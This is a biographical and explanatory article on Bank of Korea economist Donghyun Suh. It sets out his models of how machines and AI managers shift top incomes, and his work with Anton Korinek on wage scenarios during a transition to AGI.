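# Donghyun Suh: career and research on AI, wages and work

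## Education, work with Anton Korinek, and present post

Donghyun Suh (서동현) is a South Korean economist at the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, who studies how AI affects wages and employment. Some Korean newspapers spell his name Seo Donghyun. He received his doctorate from the University of Virginia in 2024, and economists who study AI cite him mainly for a working paper he wrote there with Anton Korinek, one of his advisers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) examines what would happen to output and wages if machines did more and more of the work people do, and perhaps eventually all of it.

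Economists had modeled automation long before that, including Joseph Zeira in 1998 and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in several papers from 2018 on. Korinek and Suh build on these models but focus on the last stage, when few or no tasks remain that only people can do, which is probably why others cite them. Suh's author profile on RePEc, a public index of economics research, lists about twenty works that cite the paper. They include a study of AI agents by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, one on AI and the US Federal Reserve by Sophia Kazinnik and Erik Brynjolfsson, and a World Trade Organization staff paper on trade and growth. Korinek co-wrote two of the citing works. The true number of citations is likely higher, since the index has so far covered the references of only a minority of works.

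### AGI, automation and capital

Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability of AI systems to perform all tasks that humans can perform. Others use the term more narrowly, as Korinek himself has. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, a 2023 article for a magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), he applied it to any intellectual task, and the introduction to the joint paper also refers to cognitive tasks. Software that could draft any contract but could not direct a robot to rewire a house would meet only the narrower definition. The two economists' conclusions about wages under full automation depend on the broad definition, because if people could still do physical work that no machine could do, their labor would still be scarce.

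Automation is the transfer of a work task from people to machines. A task is much smaller than a job. Korinek and Suh use their own profession as an example. An economics teacher plans the course, recalls theories, prepares slides, answers questions, grades problem sets and watches students' faces for signs of confusion. Machines may be able to do some of these tasks long before others. In the model, a task counts as automated as soon as a machine can do it. Firms then use whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, so people can keep doing an automated task only at a wage that competes with the cost of the machine.

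Capital means machines, buildings, computers and other goods that people produce to make further goods and services. Saving and investment increase it, whereas nature fixes the quantity of land and minerals, and Korinek and Suh hold labor constant in their basic model. The computers that run an AI system are capital, so when the system takes over a task, the task passes from labor to capital.

### From Yonsei to Virginia

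Suh earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Yonsei University in Seoul in 2014 and a master's in 2018. The dates come from *Donghyun Suh*, the page the University of Virginia's economics department used to introduce him to prospective employers.

The earliest publication on Suh's RePEc profile is a four-page article he published with Jin Seok Park in *Economics Letters* in 2019. It is about uncertainty and how South Korean households divide their savings among assets such as bank deposits and shares. Later studies that cite it cover topics such as stock market participation after economic shocks and the assets of rural households in China. The 2019 article is still the only journal article on the profile. RePEc lists the AGI paper only as a working paper, in series that include those of the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States and the Centre for Economic Policy Research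 in Europe.

At Virginia, his fields were macroeconomics, economic growth and the economics of AI. His job market paper, the research a new PhD shows to employers, was "Machines and Superstars", a theory of how technology changes the incomes of top earners.

The university issued his dissertation, *Labor Market Implications of Technological Change* (Suh 2024), on 6 May 2024. His advisers were Korinek, Eric Young and Eric Leeper. The first chapter is about technology and incomes in hierarchical firms, the same subject as his job market paper. The second covers the transition to AGI. The third, on capital accumulation in economies with incomplete markets, is more general macroeconomics than a study of AI.

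### The third chapter: saving without insurance

Markets are incomplete when people cannot insure against every risk to their incomes. Workers, for example, can hardly insure against a career that goes badly. People therefore save as a precaution, and their savings finance capital. The chapter is about whether the resulting amount of capital is the right one.

A two-period model shows a standard reason to doubt it. In the first period, each household decides how much to save. In the second, it earns a wage *w* on each unit of labor *e* it can supply and a return *R* on each unit of its savings *k*. The amount *e* depends partly on luck. Total savings *K* determine both prices. More capital per worker raises wages and lowers the return on capital. No household takes this into account, because its own savings are too small to change either price.

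Suppose now that everyone saves slightly more. Leaving aside the return on its own extra savings, which each household has already weighed, a household's income in the second period changes by

*e* × Δ*w* + *k* × Δ*R*.

If production has constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output, what workers as a group gain from the change in prices equals what owners of capital lose. With *L* for total labor, the expression becomes

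(*L* × Δ*w*) × (*e*/*L* − *k*/*K*).

The first bracket is positive, so a household gains if its share of all labor is larger than its share of all capital, and loses if it is smaller. These gains and losses add up to zero in money, but not necessarily in welfare, because an extra dollar is worth more to a household that has become poor.

Whether the economy has too much or too little capital depends on who is poor. If all households enter the second period with equal savings, the unlucky ones have an average share of capital and a below-average share of labor. More capital hurts them, and the economy has too much of it. But if the poor have hardly any savings and live on their wages, more capital helps them, and the economy may have too little. Economists call such an outcome "constrained inefficient", meaning that an imaginary planner could raise welfare by changing how much people save,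 even without providing the missing insurance.

Suh uses two-period models to identify the forces that determine the planner's preferred capital stock under various assumptions about the production function, which relates output to labor and capital. This function sets how strongly wages and returns react to more capital. In the extreme case where machines can always replace workers at a fixed rate, more capital changes neither wages nor returns, so Δ*w* is zero and the argument no longer applies.

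The subject is close to Korinek's older research. In 2018 he and Eduardo Dávila published an article in the *Review of Economic Studies* on pecuniary externalities, the harms or benefits that people cause one another through prices, as the savers do here.

### The work with Korinek

Korinek is a professor in the University of Virginia's economics department and at its Darden School of Business, and he directs the university's initiative on the economics of transformative AI. According to the Darden School's *Anton Korinek*, he earlier studied financial crises and the regulation of international capital flows, and he now sits on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

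Korinek came to the University of Virginia in 2018, the year Suh finished his master's degree in Seoul, and taught macroeconomic theory to its doctoral students from 2019. His curriculum vitae lists Suh's dissertation as completed in 2024, with himself as chair (Korinek, 2025). The July 2024 version, dated two months after the university issued the dissertation, still listed Suh as a current advisee and did not yet include their joint paper (Korinek, 2024).

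The earliest dated mention of that paper is in Korinek's IMF article of December 2023. The article cites "Korinek and Suh 2023", a University of Virginia working paper with the same title as the later version, and takes its projections of output and wages from the joint model. So by then the two men had a working model with numerical results. Part of it must have been recent, because two of the article's three scenarios assume that AGI arrives in five or in twenty years, the ends of a range that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had suggested only in May 2023. The March 2024 version also attributes the range to Hinton, and adds a fourth scenario, in which a burst of automation comes early but a long tail of harder tasks remains.

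The dissertation followed in May, and its second chapter uses the same framework. The extensions also match: scarce resources that nobody can produce, the automation of research itself, jobs that society reserves for humans, and workers with different skills. These documents show the order in which the work appeared, but not who proposed what. The idea may have come from Korinek, Suh's adviser, who had published on AI and income distribution with Joseph Stiglitz in 2019, or from Suh, whose other chapter on technology also depends on how difficult a task machines can perform.

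Korinek alone wrote the IMF article, in which he estimates that each of the three scenarios has a probability above 10 percent and advises governments to test their tax systems and social safety nets against all three. The joint paper is not evidence that Suh shares these opinions.

The paper's byline reads "University of Virginia, Brookings, and GovAI" after both names. Brookings is a think tank in Washington, and GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization that was then based in Oxford. Korinek was a nonresident fellow at Brookings and led the work on the economics of AI at GovAI. The byline alone does not prove that Suh had a link to either organization, and his Virginia and RePEc pages mention none.

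The paper's acknowledgments also list seminar participants at Anthropic, Google, GovAI and OpenAI, so people at leading AI companies heard about this research early. Korinek probably gave most of these seminars, since he lists 2024 talks at Anthropic, GovAI and OpenAI, though without their titles.

### At the Bank of Korea

After his PhD at the University of Virginia, Suh joined the Bank of Korea, the central bank in Seoul. The university's *Placement History*, a list of its economics PhDs' first jobs, has him under 2024 as "Economist, Bank of Korea", next to the title of his dissertation. This confirms that the Virginia theorist and the Bank of Korea economist are the same man. Three other Virginia graduates on the list, from 2021, 2022 and 2025, also started at the Bank of Korea.

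His RePEc profile still lists Virginia as his affiliation and omits his papers for the bank. The profile is otherwise fairly current and includes citations from as late as 2026, but RePEc relies on authors to update their own entries, so the old affiliation is weak evidence of where he works now.

Suh writes for the bank's Issue Notes, policy research papers that present their authors' views, not the bank's. For *Rapid Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Its Productivity Effects*, Kim, Oh and Suh (2025) surveyed Korean workers about their use of AI. The August 2025 note lists Suh as an economist in the Labor Market Research Team of the Research Department, Samil Oh as head of the team and Minjeong Kim as a junior economist. The English edition lists the three alphabetically, but the Korean edition puts Suh first, ahead of his team head, which may mean that he led the work.

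In December 2025, Suh, Han and Oh published another note, *Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals*, which used online career profiles to study people with AI skills. In June 2026, Suh, Oh and Yoon published a note titled *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does the adoption of AI raise productivity?"), which used the survey again to examine whether workers who save time with AI also produce more. Suh was then still in the same team as a *gwajang* (과장), a middle rank below team head.

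Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*, a trade press report, covered the June note and named all three authors. Oh gave a talk under the note's title at the Seoul Future Conference on 28 October 2026, as reported in Seoul Shinmun's *주제발표하는 오삼일 한국은행 조사국 고용연구팀장* (2026).

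## Machines, managers and top incomes

Since about 1980, the incomes of the highest earners in the United States have grown faster than everyone else's. In the middle of the 20th century, lower incomes grew faster and the top income share fell. In his job market paper, *Machines and Superstars*, Suh (2023) offers one explanation for both periods and applies it to AI.

Economists already had theories that explained parts of this. One group compares broad classes of workers, such as people with and without a degree, so it explains little about why the very highest incomes have grown faster than other high incomes. In Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars, small differences in talent become large differences in pay at the very top if technology lets the best performers serve a much larger market. But this theory doesn't explain why top income shares fell in the mid-century. Suh combines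 the two approaches by adding machines to a model of firms that Luis Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg developed in the 2000s.

### Workers, managers and the time limit

All work in the model consists of solving problems, which range in complexity from 0 to 1. A person with skill 0.8 can solve every problem up to 0.8 and none above it. If she works alone, she meets problems of all levels equally often and solves 80 percent of them, so her output is 0.8.

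In a firm, she passes the other 20 percent to a manager. He spends time *h* on each problem, whether or not he can solve it, and sends back the solutions he knows. Suh's examples are call center staff and their superiors, and research assistants and their professors. If the manager has skill 0.95, they solve 95 percent of her problems together. Her output in the firm therefore depends only on his skill, while her own skill determines how much of his time she takes.

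A worker of skill *x* passes on a share 1 − *x* of her problems, which costs the manager *h*(1 − *x*) of his time. He has one unit of time in total, so with *n* workers

*h*(1 − *x*)*n* = 1, which gives *n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *x*)).

If *h* = 0.5, a worker with skill 0.8 uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the manager's time, so the manager can supervise 10 such workers. A worker with skill 0.9 uses only 0.05, so the manager can supervise 20, twice as many.

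To see who gains most from better workers, suppose that less skilled workers earn 0.85 and more skilled workers earn 0.91, slightly more than each would produce alone. The team's output is the number of workers times the manager's skill, and the manager keeps what remains after wages.

| Manager's skill | Income with 10 workers of skill 0.8 | Income with 20 workers of skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 1.0 | 20 × (0.95 − 0.91) = 0.8 |
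| 0.99 | 10 × (0.99 − 0.85) = 1.4 | 20 × (0.99 − 0.91) = 1.6 |

Hiring the better workers adds 9.7 to either manager's wage bill. It adds 9.5 to the output of the first manager's team and 9.9 to that of the second, so only the second, more skilled manager gains. The wages in this example are invented. In the full model, wages adjust until supply meets demand at every skill level, and the best managers still hire the best workers.

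The best managers therefore also have the largest teams, which makes their own skill more valuable. An extra 0.01 of skill raises output by 0.1 for a manager with 10 workers and by 0.2 for one with 20. Pay rises more and more steeply toward the top, which is the superstar effect in Suh's model.

### Simple machines raise workers' wages

Suh places machines on the same scale as people. The machines work on problems and hand over those they cannot solve, but in the main part of the paper they cannot supervise anyone. Suh treats technological change as the arrival of machines that can solve harder problems than any existing machine.

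When all machines are simple, firms have three levels, with machines at the bottom, workers above them and managers at the top. Suh's examples of simple machines are conveyor belts and typewriters. Workers supervise the machines and face the same kind of time limit as managers. With *h* = 0.5 again, a machine of skill 0.2 takes 0.4 of a worker's time, so each worker can run 2.5 machines. A machine of skill 0.4 takes 0.3, so each worker can run 3.3.

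Better machines don't change the manager's capacity. If his workers have skill 0.8, he has time for the problems they can't solve on ten machines, whether four workers run the simpler machines or three run the better ones. Output per worker rises while output per manager stays the same, so workers' wages rise.

Managers gain less than workers, and the most skilled managers can lose. Because workers now run more machines, more unsolved problems reach managers, and some of the best workers become managers to handle them. Existing managers then have to hire from a slightly less skilled group, so their teams shrink. This hurts the most skilled managers most because they had the most to gain from large teams, and top income shares fall.

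### More capable machines compete with workers

Once machines can solve problems about as hard as those workers can solve, managers supervise the machines directly. Firms then have only two levels, with both machines and workers at the bottom. A manager does not care whether a person or a machine solves the easiest 90 percent of the problems.

Suppose new machines arrive that can solve 95 percent of problems. With *h* = 0.5, a manager who had 20 subordinates of skill 0.9 can now have 40 of these machines. The most skilled managers hire them because they gain most from them. Their old machines go to somewhat less skilled managers, who pass on their own machines in turn. Suh calls this a cascading effect. All managers earn more, especially the most skilled, and top income shares rise. Workers compete with a larger supply of machines for managers' time, end up with less skilled managers than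 before, and generally earn less.

So the same kind of progress can reduce inequality at one stage and increase it at another. Suh proves this for two cases, one where all machines are simple enough and one where all are advanced enough, and both proofs require *h* to be neither too high nor too low. In a range between the two cases, neither type of firm is stable, because some managers could earn more by reorganizing. Suh leaves open what firms would look like in that range, so he compares the two stages without describing the path between them.

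### US top incomes before and after 1980

Suh suggests that the United States moved from the first stage to the second around 1980. Until the late 1970s, industrial robots could do only a narrow range of tasks. In the 1980s, they became more flexible and spread beyond the car industry, while personal computers took over some office work.

The timing fits, but only qualitatively. Suh does not estimate how complex machines were in any year, or how much of the change in top income shares they account for. The model also leaves out taxes and union strength, which changed over these decades too.

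Felix Koenig studied the spread of television across the United States and found that the opening of a local station sharply raised the pay of top entertainers and hurt those below star level. This supports the idea of superstar effects, but it means television was increasing inequality among entertainers in the mid-twentieth century, when, on Suh's account, machines were reducing inequality. The two findings conflict only partly, because Suh's model includes machines that solve problems for workers but no technology that, like television, gives performers a larger audience. Mid-century technology probably pushed top incomes in both directions.

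### AI as a manager

In the last part of the paper, Suh lets machines supervise people. He gives the machines their own supervision cost, *h*ₘ, which is lower than the human cost, *h*, and looks at cases where the machines are so capable that they all become managers.

A single program could then supervise almost everyone within the time limit. With *h* = 0.5, a million workers of skill 0.8 need 100,000 human managers. If *h*ₘ is 0.000005, each worker takes one millionth of the program's time, so one program is enough. Suh shows that even a very small quantity of machines can supervise all workers below some skill level if *h*ₘ is low enough. He calls such machines nonrivalrous, meaning that helping one more worker takes almost nothing away from the others. As the program's skill approaches that of the best human, nearly all managers become workers.

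The least skilled workers gain most, because they used to have the least skilled managers. A program that can solve 98 percent of problems helps a worker whose manager could solve 92 percent much more than one whose manager could already solve 97 percent. Managers lose, since the program competes with them and they have to pay their workers more. Their losses are partly offset because former managers join the pool of workers, which lets the remaining managers hire better people. The best managers benefit most from this, as in the table above. Pay falls furthest for the least skilled managers, so pay gaps among managers widen even as top income shares fall. These wage effects come mostly from Suh's numerical examples. His formal proofs cover who becomes a manager and who works under a machine.

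The conclusion depends on several assumptions, most importantly that production still needs people. GPS can find the best route, as Suh notes, but an Uber driver still has to drive the car. If robots could drive too, the work would no longer require the driver, and better management would not raise the driver's wage. In a footnote, Suh says that the equalizing result may hold only in the short run, while highly capable software still lacks the physical machines to act on its own. His paper with Korinek on AGI removes this limit.

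*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a closely related model but reaches a different result for top earners. Its AI can give advice, and in one version it can also do ordinary work by itself. If the AI does both and is about as good as existing managers, the least knowledgeable people gain, and so do the most knowledgeable, who can use it as a cheap workforce. The most knowledgeable lose from such an AI only if it matches the best humans. So all managers lose in Suh's model partly because he considers AI that only manages. He accepts that AI workers and AI managers may arrive together, and that the effect on inequality would then depend on which has the stronger influence.

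The idea of one program for everyone also requires that supervising each worker take almost no time. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, considers the case where some decisions still need a human manager, such as an editor deciding whether to run a contested story. If each worker needs at least a thousandth of a manager's time for such decisions, no manager can supervise more than 1,000 people, however good the software. Farach assumes this minimum rather than measuring it. The minimum matters for Suh's argument only where a person has to make the decision, since a program can run on more computers when there is more to supervise.

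In the model, an AI manager earns more than an equally skilled human because it supervises more people. Its owner receives that income, so income inequality need not fall when pay inequality does. Suh leaves the effects of ownership to future work. He also assumes competitive markets. A company that owned the only AI manager able to supervise everyone could probably keep much of the gain that workers receive in the model.

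### Recent evidence on AI and skill gaps

Suh wrote in 2023 that early evidence was consistent with his result on AI managers. Less skilled call center workers, for example, had gained more from an AI assistant than their more skilled colleagues. Newer experiments often find the same. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem in an email to their boss, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without AI and 0.139 higher with it.

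This is close to what the AI manager does in Suh's model, where people of different skill produce the same output if they have the same supervisor. The gap did not close completely, partly because more educated people were somewhat better at using the assistant, a skill that Suh's model does not include. The experiment also measured performance on a fixed task, so it could not show whether an employer would still hire the less educated person once the assistant was available.

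Hiring data are less favorable for beginners. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 firms. Firms that adopt AI early tend to differ from others, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they used the dates on which each firm was due to review its existing GitHub contract. Firms had set these dates before Copilot existed, and a review made adoption easier. Among firms that adopted because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent within a year, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady and layoffs did not increase.

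Lindsey Raymond also co-wrote the call center study that Suh cited, so the contrasting results do not come from opposing groups of researchers. An AI assistant can help beginners most with each task and still reduce demand for them. The Argentine experiment resembles the case in Suh's model where AI acts as a manager, and the hiring data resemble the case where machines compete with workers. The match is loose because everyone in the model has a job and competition lowers wages, which Raymond and Dillon did not measure. Their results also cover individual firms, and the juniors these firms did not hire may have found work elsewhere.

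Ide and Talamàs explain such mixed findings by separating AI that advises people from AI that works alone. Copilot does not fit neatly into that scheme. It mainly advised engineers, by suggesting code and answering questions, until mid-2025, when the hiring data end, but junior hiring still fell. Perhaps senior engineers used it for work they would otherwise have given to junior engineers.

Coding agents carry out whole tasks on instruction, which puts the user in the position of a manager. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's own agent, Claude Code. Users with little knowledge of the subject reached a verified success in 15 percent of sessions, and those with intermediate or greater knowledge in 28 to 33 percent. The skill of the person directing the machine therefore still matters, as in Suh's model. But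 most of the advantage came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users, so there is little sign of a superstar effect. An AI model rated expertise and success from the session transcripts, and the data don't cover pay.

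## Wages on the way to AGI

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh no longer assume that production needs people. Wages then depend on how fast machines take over tasks and how fast the economy builds more machines.

### When labor stops being scarce

The model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, takes a great deal of computation, while adding up a column of numbers takes almost none. The frontier between the tasks machines can do and those they cannot do yet advances at a steady percentage rate, much as computing power has.

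The tasks are complements, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with unlimited laboratory tests and too few nurses cannot treat many more patients. As long as labor is scarce, firms therefore use capital for the automated tasks and assign all workers to the rest.

Let Φ be the automated share of tasks, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labor, in units such that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Each automated task gets *K*/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − Φ) units of labor. Labor is scarce as long as the second number is smaller than the first, which means

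Φ < (*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*).

If there is as much capital as labor, the threshold is one half. With ten units of capital per unit of labor, it is ten elevenths, or about 91 percent. Above the threshold, there are more workers than the human-only tasks can usefully absorb, so some do tasks that machines can also do. In those tasks, a worker is worth exactly as much as a unit of capital. Since workers can move between tasks, everyone's wage falls to that level, even for work that no machine can do.

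Wages begin to fall before the threshold. The following table applies the model's formulas to an economy with equal amounts of capital and labor and moderately strong complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Output and the wage are both 1 without automation.

| Automated share of tasks | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 1.38 | 0.09 |
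| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 50% or more | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation puts idle or crowded capital to better use, which raises output and wages. It also leaves workers with fewer tasks, which lowers wages. At first the gain is larger, because capital is so abundant in the few tasks it can do. Near the threshold the gain disappears, and further automation only lowers wages.

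With ten times as much capital as labor and stronger complementarity, wages fall later and much more steeply. They rise until machines can do roughly 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before that share reaches ten elevenths (about 91 percent). In such an economy, a long history of automation raising wages would be poor evidence that further automation will raise them.

### The race between automation and capital

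The amount of capital is fixed in these examples. In reality, automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and more capital makes labor scarcer again. Increasing capital from 10 to 19 units per unit of labor raises the threshold from 10/11 to 19/20.

How fast capital can grow depends on how much people save. In the model, a household weighs consumption now against consumption later, and once machines do nearly everything, the economy's growth rate approaches

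(*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η* = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 18 percent a year.

Here *A* is what a unit of capital produces in a year, *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year, *ρ* is the household's impatience, and *η* is its dislike of uneven consumption over time. Korinek and Suh use these numbers in their simulations.

In another scenario, there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, so machines never become able to do them all, but the share left to people shrinks at a constant rate.

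| Yearly fall in the share of unautomated tasks | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 18% | none, after a collapse |

When the automation rate is at most 9 percent a year, wages grow at twice that rate. Capital is plentiful, but the economy is held back by a lack of tasks to use it on, so faster automation helps workers. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow at twice the difference between 18 percent and the automation rate, because capital is now scarce. Above 18 percent, automation advances faster than capital grows, and the economy crosses the threshold permanently.

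In the March 2024 text, Korinek and Suh write that labor's share of income tends to one in the middle range, which includes the 12 percent case. This is almost certainly a slip, because the amount of labor is constant, and if wages grow 12 percent a year while output grows 18 percent, labor's share must tend to zero. In their appendix proof, capital's share tends to one. Workers in this case get much richer but receive almost none of the economy's income.

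If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, machines eventually reach it, and then no amount of saving can keep wages up. With the paper's parameters, the highest wage that unlimited capital could produce is *A*/(1 − Φ)², where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do. That is 100 times *A* at 90 percent and 10,000 times *A* at 99 percent, but at 100 percent the wage is only *A*. Each new machine makes the remaining human work more valuable until machines can do that work too.

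### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. In all four, machines can do 61 percent of tasks at the start and there are 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, which puts the threshold at 82 percent. Workers initially receive 66 percent of income.

In the "business as usual" scenario, the share of unautomated tasks falls by 1 percent a year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages grow almost as fast, roughly as in rich countries over the past century.

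In the "baseline AGI scenario", machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse some time before full automation. In the "aggressive" scenario, AGI arrives after five years and wages collapse after about three. By the model's formulas, the wage falls by nearly two thirds in both scenarios, from about 1.4 to 0.5, and stays there while output growth approaches 18 percent a year. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research, Korinek (2024) describes output growing more than tenfold and wages collapsing in the AGI scenarios.

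The fourth path begins with a burst of automation, as might happen if AI quickly learned most office work, but leaves a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do. Wages collapse here too, but the economy keeps accumulating capital, and around year 9 it has enough to make labor scarce again, after which wages rise. The recovery may come too late for someone who loses a career in year 2. The model does not capture this, because its workers move between tasks instantly and without retraining.

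The model does not estimate when AGI will arrive. Korinek (2024) notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that Hinton made his 2023 guess of 5 to 20 years "without much confidence".

The collapse in wages doesn't make anyone in the model poor, because a single representative household owns all the labor and capital and gains far more in capital income than it loses in wages. Most real households live mainly on wages. The paper therefore supports a claim about what labor would earn, but not about poverty without further assumptions about who owns the machines. Ownership may also affect the race. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines an economy in which workers' savings help pay for automation, and those savings disappear as a source of funding once labor income collapses.

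### Natural resources, research and limits on automation

Korinek and Suh's most pessimistic extension adds a resource that nobody can produce, such as land or minerals. Capital then faces diminishing returns and eventually stops growing, while automation continues. Labor always stops being scarce eventually, even if machines can never do some tasks. When 10 percent of income goes to the resource, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25.

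This probably overstates the danger for the near future. Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They put the share of natural resources in income below 5 percent and see no marked rise. They add that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Output in the extension also stagnates partly because technology, apart from automation, does not improve. If other technology keeps improving, output can keep growing on a fixed amount of land.

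Another extension lets machines do research, so that technology itself improves faster. This lifts the value of capital and labor alike. If automation goes far enough, output and wages formally reach infinity in finite time. The condition is

Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − *θ*)) > 1,

where Γ is the automated share of research tasks, and *θ* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A negative *θ* means that ideas get harder to find. If *θ* is −1 and machines do half of all research tasks, the explosion starts once they can do more than 75 percent of production tasks. Nobody should take the infinity literally. Korinek and Suh themselves expect scarce resources to slow both production and research eventually, but they don't combine the two extensions, so the paper leaves open whether wages would rise or fall when both forces are at work.

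Society could also deliberately keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They then consider a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. With their parameters, the government would let the share of human tasks shrink by 9 percent a year, the best rate in the table above. In the 20-year scenario, it would not need to intervene until year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing.

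The loss in output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost 100 percent of what it could have produced. That loss is measured against an economy growing 18 percent a year, so it does not mean that people become poorer than today. It does make redistribution look attractive, because once the loss reaches 95 percent, a 5 percent tax on the fully automated economy would raise as much as the slowed economy produces in total, if the tax did not reduce saving. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive the condition under which all income flows to the owners of capital, and they favor a tax-funded basic income as the remedy. That remedy is politically vulnerable because people who live on transfers depend on others' willingness to keep paying, while scarce workers can bargain for themselves.

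When workers differ in skill, the losses come at different times. Each worker in this version can do tasks up to some level of complexity. Once machines pass that level, the worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The remaining work goes to workers who can do more complex tasks than machines can, and their pay can rise without limit while their number shrinks toward zero. This resembles the superstar effect in Suh's job market paper, but here it comes from the scarcity of skill rather than team size.

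Another extension accounts for the shortage of AI chips. The basic model assumes that capital can move to any automated task, but existing equipment, such as a truck, cannot run a language model. After a sudden advance in AI, companies first have to build the computers. Wages fall while the new computers replace workers and rise again once all of those workers have moved to other tasks. Returns on the computers are very high at first and fall as more of them come into use.

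### Restrepo's account of work after AGI

Pascual Restrepo of Yale University, who names Korinek and Suh's paper among his influences, has since written about the same transition in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Like Korinek and Suh, he concludes that labor's share of income goes to zero, but he disagrees with them about what work will be left and what it will pay.

Restrepo assumes that AI will become able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that computing power will grow without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from "accessory" work, which it doesn't. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while fine dining and live performance may be accessory. Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, but people may keep some accessory work because automating it would waste computing power.

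In Korinek and Suh's main model, every task is a bottleneck, so a task that only people can do becomes more and more valuable as the rest of the economy grows. This is why wages can rise forever in their business-as-usual scenario. In Restrepo's model, the work left to people does not become more valuable. Their wages stop growing and cannot exceed the cost of the computation that would replace them.

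That limit could be high for a while. Restrepo puts the computing capacity of the economy at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all existing computers together would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The limit is also higher for people whose work takes more computation to copy. Korinek and Suh assume instead that a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labor in every automated task, so everyone in their main model earns the same after full automation.

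The two models also differ on automated research. Restrepo finds sustained growth but no explosion, in part because he takes the growth of computing power as given. In Korinek and Suh's extension, higher output allows more investment in machines. The machines make more discoveries, and these raise output further.

Restrepo's chapter is in a 2026 book that Korinek edited with Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson. Korinek and Suh's paper was still a working paper in August 2026, according to the Darden School of Business.

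### Will rising wages bring their own end?

The most damaging objection to the scenario in which wages rise forever is that high wages are a reason to automate. In the model, the frontier of automation advances at a pace that doesn't depend on wages. Suppose a machine that could replace any worker cost $1 million a year and the worker earned $60,000. Nobody would buy the machine at first, but if wages grew 2 percent a year and its cost stayed the same, it would become worth buying after about 142 years. At 12 percent growth, it would take about 25. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work are possible at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

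In her blog post *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham applies this argument to the business-as-usual scenario, crediting "Phil", evidently Philip Trammell. She had hoped that people could stay ahead by taking on ever more complex tasks, and found the argument "pretty sobering".

A defender of the scenario can answer that some tasks may be impossible for machines at any price, as the model assumes, or that society may forbid their automation. Both answers are consistent, but they make endless wage growth depend on a permanent barrier to automation, because slow technical progress alone would not be enough. Korinek co-wrote the argument against his earlier scenario, and he and Trammell thank a Don Suh, presumably Donghyun Suh, for research assistance. Their survey appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

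Other economists stress that technology creates new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply in the paper that new jobs only recombine old tasks. For example, writing instructions for an AI system is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result. This is a good answer to the claim that machines will necessarily be unable to do new jobs, but a less convincing reason to ignore those jobs, because they could still shift demand toward old tasks that machines do badly. The model excludes that possibility by keeping the importance of each task fixed.

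### How others have used the scenarios

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the 20-year scenario as a possible path for the world economy, with growth rising from about 2 to 18 percent a year. This relies heavily on the 18 percent figure, which follows directly from the assumption that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. If it produced 0.3 units, the same formula would give 8 percent. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) is more cautious, citing the paper behind the scenario as one of several whose results together show that output after AGI is "radically assumption-sensitive".

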